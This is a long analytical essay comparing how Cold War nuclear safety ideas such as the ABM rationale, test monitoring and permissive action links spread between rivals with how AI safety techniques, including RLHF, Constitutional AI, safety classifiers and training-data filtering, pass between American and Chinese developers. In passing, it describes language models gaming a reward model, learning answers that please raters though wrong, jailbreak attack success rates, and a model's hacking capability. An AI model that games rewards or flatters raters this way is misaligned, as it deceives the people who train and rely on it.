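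The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in May 1972, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two ABM sites each, one around the capital and one around a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. Two years later the two governments cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A companion agreement limited offensive missiles.

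Adler and Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, both give experts much of the credit. Adler concentrates on the American experts, whose theories shaped expectations at home before spreading to the Soviet Union, while Evangelista studies the Soviet recipients. His *Unarmed Forces* (1999) concludes that networks of scientists and other activists were sometimes crucial to Soviet policy because they supplied a closed society with information and ideas, and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones.

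Evangelista's case that scientists influenced Soviet policy on missile defence rests on their access to the leadership and on timing. Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash had personal and institutional links to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, to Kosygin, and to the small commission that handled arms control. The leaders became familiar with the strategic argument in the same years that these scientists were advocating it. Evangelista has very little direct evidence of a scientist putting the argument to a leader, so he has to infer this last and most important step.

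### Cost, parity and bargaining

Other explanations don't depend on scientists having persuaded anyone. One is that missile defence cost too much and did not work. The Soviet Union ended up with 64 interceptors around Moscow, fewer than it had planned, and missiles with several warheads could overwhelm them. Leaders who had given up on the technology could sign away the right to deploy more of it, losing almost nothing and getting better relations with Washington in return. In the rule for adopting a safety technique, this means *C* had fallen close to zero.

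Strategic parity fits the timing of the Soviet shift better than any other explanation. Soviet missile numbers caught up with American ones around 1970. After that, a limit on defences no longer preserved an American lead, and Kosygin's objection lost its force. Johnson had already offered at Glassboro to discuss offensive weapons, so the change in the following year was mainly in the Soviet position.

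The two governments may also have wanted to restrain each other's programmes. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced an ABM system called Safeguard. Soviet leaders who expected it to be better than their own system had a reason to stop both. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's senior policymakers valued the treaty because it could check, if not halt, the Soviet missile threat. Either government could therefore have wanted the treaty without believing that ABM systems were dangerous in themselves.

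None of these accounts fully explains why the Soviet side proposed such extensive limits on defences. If its leaders still had some hope for the technology, as Evangelista believes, they needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists' argument gave them one. If they had already lost hope, they would probably have signed anyway. The evidence does not show which was the case, so I would not conclude that the scientists were decisive. They very probably spread the idea among their Soviet colleagues and helped leaders understand it, at a time when cost and parity already favoured a deal.

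Soviet officials used the American rationale in public and in the negotiations. The shared wording is good evidence that they borrowed the rationale, but it doesn't show that they believed it, since they may have used it simply because their counterparts understood it. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Soviet government framed "strategic stability" around mutual vulnerability to constrain the expansion of the American arsenal under Ronald Reagan in the 1980s. A rival may therefore adopt a safety idea partly to restrain the country that invented it.

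### What the archives can settle

American and British records show what Soviet leaders told foreigners, and when. They show that Kosygin had heard the argument by early 1967 and that he refused to hold talks on defences alone that June, but not what he and Brezhnev said to each other afterwards.

Evangelista worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. In *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a conversation recorded by Russian Peace and Democracy, he said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. One of his most valuable finds was a report that Millionshchikov drafted in September 1972 on the first 15 years of Soviet participation in Pugwash. But Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the treaty to justify continued government support, so he had every reason to present the movement's achievements favorably.

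Pugwash is also hard to study. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles. Finding a memorandum from a scientist to Brezhnev, followed by a change in the negotiators' instructions, would greatly strengthen the case for influence, but the instructions might still have changed a few months later for other reasons.

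### Test bans and receptive leaders

Efforts to ban nuclear tests gave scientists a more technical job, because governments would not sign a ban unless they could detect cheating. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva at their governments' request. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of roughly 170 to 180 monitoring posts, which they thought could identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened treaty negotiations that autumn and stopped testing during the talks.

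New data from American underground tests soon suggested that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had assumed when they reached the agreement. American negotiators wanted to revise the network, and the Soviet side suspected them of reopening a settled question for political reasons. The experts shared standards of evidence, but their governments did not trust each other enough to accept a correction. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowing them underground.

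In 1986 scientists arranged nuclear test monitoring themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests the previous summer, but American officials doubted that anyone could verify a permanent ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and within weeks American seismologists were setting up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government had resisted foreign monitors on its territory for decades. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments held a joint experiment in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site.

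The seismometers are firmer evidence of adoption than the ABM case, because anyone could see that they were there. The origin of Gorbachev's test moratorium is less certain. Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces*, says the moratorium came at least partly from outside groups and not from creative thinking in the defence and foreign ministries. The American government kept testing regardless, until Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992.

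That contrast fits an argument in Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995). The Soviet state was secretive and centralised, which made it hard for foreign ideas to enter. But because a few people at the top made the decisions, a scientist who reached a receptive leader could change policy quickly. Without such a leader, the scientist had no other way to influence policy. After 1989, when Soviet politics opened up, campaigners were freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting the government to carry them out.

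Strategic defence is another of Evangelista's examples. After Reagan announced a space-based defence programme in 1983, Soviet scientists argued that cheap countermeasures would be a better response than a Soviet copy. Gorbachev was open to that advice. Sakharov had made a related argument in 1967 but failed to persuade the leadership of the time, which was not open to it. If AI companies work similarly, safety researchers' influence may be both greatest and least secure at a company where one person decides what to release.

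### The Biological Weapons Convention

Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. In April 1972, a month before the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. On paper, the two powers now followed the same norm.

The Soviet government then expanded its own programme. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, which did secret weapons research under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Here too, scientists had influence because leaders listened to them, but they used it to argue for weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice president of the Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering, then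 emerging in Western laboratories, had military uses.

Compliance with the ABM Treaty was much easier to check than compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Interceptor sites and their radars are large, and satellites can photograph them. In 1983, American intelligence found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and a laboratory making a weapon can look much like one making a vaccine. The convention also required the Soviet military to give up weapons it considered promising, while the ABM Treaty restricted a system that barely worked. Some people in the Soviet biological weapons programme also assumed that the United States was cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, believed this until he visited former American weapons sites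 in 1991.

Outsiders had a warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this account plausible when Soviet doctors presented it to them in the 1980s. The programme continued under Gorbachev, while American seismologists were working in Kazakhstan. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

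## Sharing nuclear weapon safety devices with rivals

Some safety measures benefit a weapon's owner as well as the people it might kill. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Soldiers can guard the weapon without knowing the code, which a higher authority sends only with an order to use the weapon. A thief or mutinous officer who seized the weapon could not set off a nuclear explosion. PALs let a country keep its whole arsenal, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to give up their biological weapons.

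Early American PALs were electromechanical switches with a four-digit code. Someone trying all 10,000 combinations at 30 seconds each would need about three and a half days. Later models had longer codes and shut down after a few wrong guesses. If a six-digit lock allows ten guesses, a thief has one chance in 100,000 of guessing the code. Designers also began burying the lock deep inside the warhead to stop a thief from wiring around it. A PAL does not stop a fire or a plane crash from setting off a weapon's explosives, and it does not stop a leader who has the code from using the weapon.

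The American government first worried about its own weapons in Europe, some of which were in the hands of allied forces. *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) describes a crash programme to fit them with locks called permissive action links (PALs), proposed by Jerome Wiesner, President John F. Kennedy's science adviser. The United States also had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons. If a Soviet officer fired a missile without orders, the United States might retaliate before learning that the Soviet government had not meant to attack. The main argument against helping the Soviet Union was that a government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire, a form of risk compensation.

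### Ding's four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses archival records and interviews to compare four cases and examine why the United States has helped some rivals secure their nuclear weapons and refused others. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs) in the early 1960s, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, but withheld them from China in the 1990s, when relations were much better. This is the opposite of what one would expect if hostility decided the matter.

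| Recipient | Period | Technology | Contact between weapons scientists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | Basic | Little | Shared |
| Russia | 1990s and 2000s | Complex | Extensive | Shared |
| China | 1990s | Complex | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan | After its 1998 nuclear tests | Complex | Little | Withheld |

Ding argues that a technology's features determine what kind of help is feasible. The basic idea of a PAL is simple. The weapon contains a coded switch, and the code is kept somewhere else. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, could therefore describe the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962. Soviet engineers could understand the principle without meeting an American, and the speech did not tell them how to build a better warhead.

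Advanced PALs are harder to share. Engineers have to fit the lock to a particular warhead's layout so that a thief cannot bypass it. They also need a secure way to manage the codes, and confidence that the lock will open when it should. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people pass on mainly by working together because they cannot fully write it down. An American adviser would have to answer questions about where the lock goes and what it connects to, and the answers could reveal how American warheads work. The recipient would have to describe its own warheads to get useful advice. The Asia Experts Forum interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* quotes Ding's conclusion that strong technical cooperation is "crucial to building the trust for scientists to transfer tacit knowledge".

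Close contact is also politically harder than a speech, which takes an afternoon, because an exchange needs visas, money and official approval for years. If opponents had a one-in-ten chance of stopping an exchange in any given year, it would have a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten.

There is stronger evidence that the United States shared the idea of coded locks with the Soviet Union than that the Soviets used it. Soviet designers did develop coded locks, but they may have done so independently, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want tight control over their officers.

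### The exchange with Russia

In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, asked Washington for help with weapon safety and with storing material from dismantled warheads. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, reports that Congress responded promptly. The United States provided armoured blankets to protect warheads from bullets and rail cars that let guards monitor shipments, and it helped develop containers that could survive an accident. This equipment sits outside the warhead, so the two countries could work on it without discussing much of the warhead's design.

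More sensitive work followed under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement of 1994. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) lists topics including safe storage, the ageing of high explosives, and ways to detect tampering with containers. In one project, scientists from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked with VNIIA, a Russian institute, on monitoring warheads in storage and in transit. VNIIA built an automated monitoring system entirely from Russian technology, along with a facility that simulated real operations. The Americans and Russians then evaluated the design and test results together.

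VNIIA's choice makes sense for a country that has to worry about hidden sensors in foreign equipment. It also meant the Russians could gain from American experience without installing an American device. But the project ended just before a full test planned for December 2008, and Pregenzer does not report that Russia used the system to guard real warheads. In the terms used for AI developers, VNIIA used shared research in a prototype, with no demonstrated effect on the arsenal.

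The exchange also depended on both countries benefiting. In a round table published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), one participant recalled telling an American official that an exchange that benefited only one side would raise suspicion. Russian and American weapons scientists had comparable experience, so each could expect to learn from the other.

### The exchange with China

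China had much less experience to trade. It conducted 45 or 46 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives an insider's account of the contacts between the two countries. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997, and strongly favoured working with China.

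Chinese scientists had asked for help with PALs well before the 1990s. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and brought the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials turned it down, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

Hecker's team concluded in 1994 that China relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which means that an accidental detonation at any single point in the explosives produces no significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to use conventional high explosives rather than insensitive ones, which are much less likely to go off by accident. Chinese weapons scientists were interested in working on these problems, and Hecker recommended including weapon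 safety in a joint programme.

In July 1994 the State Department approved a technical exchange programme between American and Chinese laboratories but limited it to arms control and nonproliferation. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, describes how it worked from the point of view of a Sandia manager who helped run it. Officials from six American agencies oversaw the exchange. Both countries contributed equipment and expertise, and the United States sent no money. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons.

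The largest project, held at a civilian institute near Beijing in the summer of 1998, demonstrated ways to protect and track nuclear material. China provided the room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The technology was fairly complex, but it was for guarding a room and revealed nothing about warheads.

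Fear of revealing secrets limited the exchange on the Chinese side as well as the American one. In 1996 American scientists suggested that the two countries jointly analyse seismic signals from mining, which would help them distinguish mine blasts from nuclear tests. A Chinese institute that had run nuclear tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out the size of past explosions.

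China used some of what it learned. Hecker reports that Chinese specialists who trained at American laboratories laid the foundation of the country's system for safeguarding nuclear material, and applied accounting methods first at two nuclear power plants. He believes that China's weapons complex later benefited through the country's civilian institutes, but says that the Americans do not know how much it adopted because they lost contact with it.

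### The Cox Report and the end of the programme

In 1995 a man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had obtained detailed information about American warheads, including the W-88, a submarine missile warhead. A U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox took up the matter in 1998 and later concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. The laboratory exchange collapsed after press reports in March 1999 about suspected spying at Los Alamos.

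The government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos, and prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement. They never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious.

The espionage concern was real, but the evidence did not show that the leak came from the exchange. The walk-in had approached the CIA before the programme's first joint projects began. In 1999, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also recommended a separate assessment of laboratory contacts, noting their possible value for safety. *Cox report and the US-China arms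 control technical exchange program* (1999), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says that the programme had elaborate controls from the beginning. Livermore took part in the programme and had an interest in defending it, but Prindle had described the same close oversight before the scandal.

American agencies and Congress then discouraged contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories, and China ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. When Chinese scientists considered resuming it in 2004, a Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The wording mattered personally to the Chinese scientists because the Cox Report had led many people in China to believe that the scientists' achievements were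 stolen.

Civilian work resumed, and in 2016 the United States and China opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. The weapons exchange did not recover, though Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported a proposal to restart it with less sensitive work. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that still brings experts from both countries together, reported that official contact on nuclear security had broken down altogether by 2026.

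### Political cost and fear of proliferation

Ding plays down two other explanations for why the United States helps some rivals and not others. One is political: leaders refuse when they expect a backlash at home or have poor relations with the recipient. The Soviet case counts against the simple version of this, since the United States helped Moscow in the early 1960s, when relations were terrible. But politics mattered more in the Chinese case than Ding allows. Hecker and the Chinese scientists wanted to discuss weapon safety and had spent years building contacts. American officials kept the subject out of the programme, mainly because they worried about espionage and about China's possible links to nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

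If politics determines whether scientists may work together, a lack of close cooperation is not a fully separate explanation for the refusal. Technology and politics seem to have combined. China needed an exchange rather than just a speech, and American officials could restrict that exchange and later shut it down. Russia also needed an exchange, but the danger of unguarded warheads after the Soviet collapse made refusing look riskier than helping.

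The other explanation is fear of proliferation. Safety assistance might reward countries for building nuclear weapons, or pass on knowledge that helps them build more. This fits Pakistan well, because the Nonproliferation Treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state and forbids helping countries without that status make nuclear weapons. It fits China less well, because China tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so the ban does not apply to it. The officials who refused Agnew may have read the treaty cautiously, or used it to avoid a harder argument.

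The Chinese request supports Ding's argument. By 1982 the basic idea of a PAL had been public for about 20 years, so Chinese scientists presumably wanted details they could not get from a speech. Hecker's team thought Russia might have given China such help by 1994. If it did, China's difficulty was finding a willing partner as well as the complexity of the technology.

China also made progress without an American partner. It claimed to have demonstrated insensitive high explosives in a nuclear test in July 1996, although its exchange with the United States did not cover warhead design. After China stopped testing, its weapons academy appears to have followed the American approach to maintaining warheads without test explosions, which combines old test data, simulations and laboratory experiments. American scientists had described this approach widely in open publications. China also spent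 heavily on new facilities over two decades, and scientists returning from the West brought an understanding of how American laboratories worked. Complex methods can therefore spread between rivals without official cooperation, but slowly and at great expense.

Those returning scientists also illustrate the main risk of sharing know-how. A Chinese scientist who learned how Americans check a computer model against an experiment could use that skill to make a warhead safer or more powerful. Hecker argues that China was more interested in how Americans built good research institutions than in particular weapon secrets, and that such knowledge stays useful for much longer.

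### Sorting AI safety work

Ding's argument suggests asking what a rival AI developer would need, beyond a written account, to use a piece of safety work.

| What the rival needs | AI safety work | Main risk in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| A published description | The basic method of RLHF, rules for filtering training data, incident-reporting forms | The method may also improve the rival's products |
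| Code or data | Tests for dangerous abilities, programs that block weapons questions | Test questions may contain hazardous information, and attackers may study the blocking program |
| Access to another developer's systems | Joint tests of an unreleased model, checks on how a company used its chips | Visitors may learn about model weights, training methods or security weaknesses |

A developer often needs more than a published description to use a training method well. Any competent laboratory can understand RLHF from a paper, but good results depend on choosing the right people to compare answers and on noticing when a model has learned to give wrong answers that those people like. Still, a developer can practise on its own model without showing a rival anything, so most published training methods are more like the basic PAL than an advanced one.

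Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share because their contents can be dangerous. Detailed questions and answers about making a pathogen would help a developer test its model, but they could also help someone make the pathogen. Developers could instead share the test's format and scoring rules and let each country's experts write the questions. VNIIA did something similar when it worked with American scientists on monitoring but built the system from Russian parts.

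An American evaluator can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission or help, but a Chinese evaluator cannot do the same with an American model whose weights are private. Neither evaluator can learn much from published weights about models that a company uses only internally, or about what the company left out of the training data.

Bucknall and colleagues assess possible areas of cooperation by asking whether the work would advance a rival's capabilities, leak sensitive information or create openings for sabotage. They consider shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) among the more suitable areas. Researchers can develop verification methods on dummy systems first, as the Americans and Russians did with warhead monitoring, so the work can begin before rivals settle the question of access to real systems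 in their data centres.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a more cautious lesson from PALs. It suggests that the United States may be safer discussing risk-management protocols and incident reporting than cooperating on technical matters. That would reduce the chance of improving Chinese AI capabilities, but it would also leave out most of the tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise a serious incident.

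### Where the comparison fails

A permissive action link (PAL) makes a warhead harder to steal or misuse without making its explosion any larger. AI developers often can't separate safety from performance in this way. RLHF, for example, makes models both safer and more useful. A developer that invents such a method therefore has a stronger reason to keep the details private.

PALs also depend on being hard to remove, whereas someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can copy the altered version with almost no effort. A PAL solves a fairly well-defined problem, keeping people without the code from using a weapon. AI developers have no similarly dependable way to prevent loss of control, so even the best method a developer can share may not work well enough.

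The laboratories in Ding's cases worked for governments, which could authorise an exchange or end it. AI companies publish research without waiting for a diplomatic agreement, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. Both should help AI safety work spread more easily than warhead safety did. But a government may have less power to make its companies use a rival's method than Moscow had over its weapons institutes.

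All four of Ding's cases also have the United States as the potential donor, and in most of them it was well ahead, so they provide little evidence about whether American developers would accept safety work from China.

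## Published research and the techniques in competitors' models

American officials could refuse to help China with weapon locks, but Chinese engineers don't need anyone's approval to read a paper from OpenAI, and American engineers can read Chinese papers just as freely. Several groups have tried to measure this exchange by counting joint papers, safety papers and citations. The counts give a rough idea of who works with whom and who reads whom. Finding out what developers use is harder, because it requires looking for particular techniques in the technical reports in which companies describe how they built their models.

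### Counting papers and citations

Co-authorship figures from Bucknall and colleagues show China replacing Britain as American safety researchers' main foreign partner, which suggests close contact. But the figures stop in 2022, because data for the next two years were incomplete, and most of the Chinese models that now compete with American ones came later. The figures also cover only papers with an American author. A paper with authors in the United States, China and Britain counts once for China and once for Britain. Bucknall and colleagues define technical safety work broadly, as research aimed at making AI systems safer or at methods for governing them, but they took the paper counts from an outside dataset.

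*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) seems to contradict them. It finds that American and Chinese scientists have little tendency to work together, and have had even less since 2015. The study covers all of science, but the results probably differ mainly because it compares the amount of collaboration with what chance would predict. Suppose American researchers write 1,000 papers with foreign co-authors, and 30% of the available foreign researchers are in China. Random pairing would produce 300 papers with Chinese co-authors. If the real number is 250, China can still be the largest partner, even though 250 is fewer than expected.

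The same study finds that researchers in both countries strongly prefer to cite work from home. Chinese researchers also cite American work far more than Americans cite Chinese work, and Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese research. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) applies a similar method to almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It compares the real citation network with randomised versions, and counts a link between two countries as significant only if it differs from the randomised result by at least two standard deviations. Neither study separates safety from other research. If safety papers follow the general pattern, American ideas reach Chinese researchers much more easily than Chinese ideas reach Americans.

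Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). An earlier Concordia AI report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), gives an average of nearly 15 a month for the six months before May 2024. "Frontier" here covers the problems of the most capable models, such as how to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and how to test for power-seeking. This definition is narrower than the one Bucknall and colleagues use, so dividing one count by the other would be a mistake.

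Monthly output of Chinese AI safety papers nearly quadrupled in two years, although a single month can be unusual and the total doesn't show whether safety makes up a larger share of Chinese AI research. The number of research groups Concordia AI considers important rose from 11 to 28. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. Most of this work therefore comes from people who don't decide how commercial models are trained.

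Citations are also limited evidence of use, because researchers often cite papers only as background, to compare results, or to disagree with them. A statement in a technical report that the developers followed a particular method, with certain changes, is much better evidence. Several Chinese reports include such statements.

### Training on human preferences

RLHF is the easiest technique to trace. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version in June 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to the desired behavior. After about 900 choices, the robot could do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula.

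For a language model, the method has three steps.

1. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.
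3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Without the penalty, the model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with human feedback in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training also made the models worse at some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some of the original training text back in.

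Alibaba described the same approach 18 months later in its *Qwen Technical Report* of September 2023, citing both papers as the ones it had followed. It also mixed in original training text, which it said was to reduce the "alignment tax". It reported that giving this text too much weight interferes with the preference training, while giving it too little barely reduces the tax. A team usually learns such details by running the method, so the report is good evidence for the third level of adoption, using the research. The citations and the borrowed phrase "alignment tax" leave little doubt about where the method came from.

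In January 2024 DeepSeek reported using direct preference optimisation, a method that Stanford researchers had published the previous May. It trains the language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. A month later DeepSeek published a method of its own, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The usual approach trains an additional model to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. GRPO instead generates several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so training makes the model more likely to write answers like the one that scored 6 and less likely to write answers like the one that scored 2. Not needing the additional model saves memory, which matters to a company short of chips.

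DeepSeek used GRPO for the preference training of its DeepSeek-V2 model in May 2024 and reported that this training lowered the model's score on a reasoning test, an effect it called an "alignment tax", citing OpenAI for the term. In its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek reported that the model scored 63.7% on a test of factual questions in Chinese and would have scored over 70% without safety training, which had taught it to refuse some of the questions. Part of that loss may be unrelated to preventing harm, because China's rules on generative AI also cover political content, and a model trained to avoid politics will refuse some harmless factual questions.

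Preference training spread quickly despite its cost, as the decision rule predicts for a technique that also improves the product.

### Written principles and safety classifiers

Anthropic published a variant of RLHF called Constitutional AI in December 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, whereas people do the comparing in ordinary RLHF. The developer needs far fewer human judgements and can change the model's standards by editing the list.

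Two years after Anthropic published its paper on constitutional AI, DeepSeek cited it in the technical report on DeepSeek-V3 and wrote that it had used "the constitutional AI approach". It had the model vote on its own answers and used the votes as feedback. This is one of the clearest public cases of a developer taking a method from a foreign rival. But Anthropic had designed the method to make an assistant harmless, and DeepSeek may not have had the same purpose. It used the method mainly where no simple rule could tell a good answer from a bad one, and the benefit it reported was better results in subjective evaluations.

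Moonshot's technical report on *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint stage of reinforcement learning in which the model is trained in real and simulated environments. For tasks with no checkable answer, the model compares its own answers using written criteria, which resembles Constitutional AI. Moonshot also red-teamed the model with Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool from an American start-up. A foreign tool is easier to use than a foreign method is to reproduce, because the tool's developers have already worked out most of the details.

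A safety classifier is a separate program that labels a user's request or a model's answer as safe or unsafe, and a host can use one as a guardrail. In December 2023, Meta published Llama Guard, a language model with 7 billion parameters that it had trained further on about 14,000 labelled examples in six categories of harm. Alibaba published Qwen3Guard in September 2025, with the same basic design but about 1.19 million labelled examples and support for 119 languages. Its technical report compares it with Llama Guard. Alibaba added a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, so that each host can decide how strict to be. It also added a version that checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. Qwen3Guard's categories include politically sensitive topics.

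Meta probably influenced the design of Qwen3Guard, but Chinese companies had already been filtering text for years to comply with censorship rules. The supplement to DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1 describes the company's own system, in which a list of keywords first picks out suspicious conversations and a language model then reviews them using written instructions. Chinese internet companies have long used keyword lists. The second step could have come from foreign research, or DeepSeek could have thought of it independently, since using a language model for review is an obvious idea.

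Classifiers can be expensive to run. According to figures Anthropic published in January 2025, one classifier system cut the success rate of attacks on the model from 86% to 4.4%, but it also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. A company that spends $100 million a year running its model would pay almost $24 million more for that protection. A developer that publishes its weights would get less protection for the same money, because people who download the model can run it without the classifiers.

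### Removing hazardous training data

Removing hazardous training data suits open-weight models better, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had filtered information on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from GPT-4o's training data, and in August 2025 it reused the filters for its own open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance*, published that month by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, compared models of 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well on unrelated tasks, and they still lacked the knowledge after retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the removed text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. It did not stop a model from using hazardous information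 supplied in the prompt.

Developers mean different things by "safety filtering". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the term for removing personal information, sexual content, and duplicate text that a model might memorise. It mentions filters for individual harms only as a plan for future training. A survey that asked companies whether they filter training data for safety would not distinguish Beam from a model filtered so that it doesn't know how to make a pathogen.

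Moonshot gave much more detail about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had noticed its model getting steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had trained it to. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general data used in the middle of training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

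Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeded if it made the program run code of its choice within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
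| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the data cut K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. The share of tasks that the model failed within three attempts doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released, filtered model is still capable at hacking, and a patient attacker could make up much of the difference with more attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the filtered model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts, compared with 54% for the unfiltered version. It would then succeed 94% of the time within five attempts, more often than the unfiltered version does within three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the extra attempts would help less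 than this.

The removal makes more sense given Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. DeepSeek's open-weight model already scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten it, and the released version did not. Moonshot also argued that its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders check old code. This comes close to the fifth level of adoption, because the company changed what it released after measuring a danger, although it chose the test, the principle and the comparison itself.

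The filtering seems to have reduced the model's ordinary coding ability only slightly. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Moonshot, just below the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The unfiltered version's score on the same test would show how much ability was lost.

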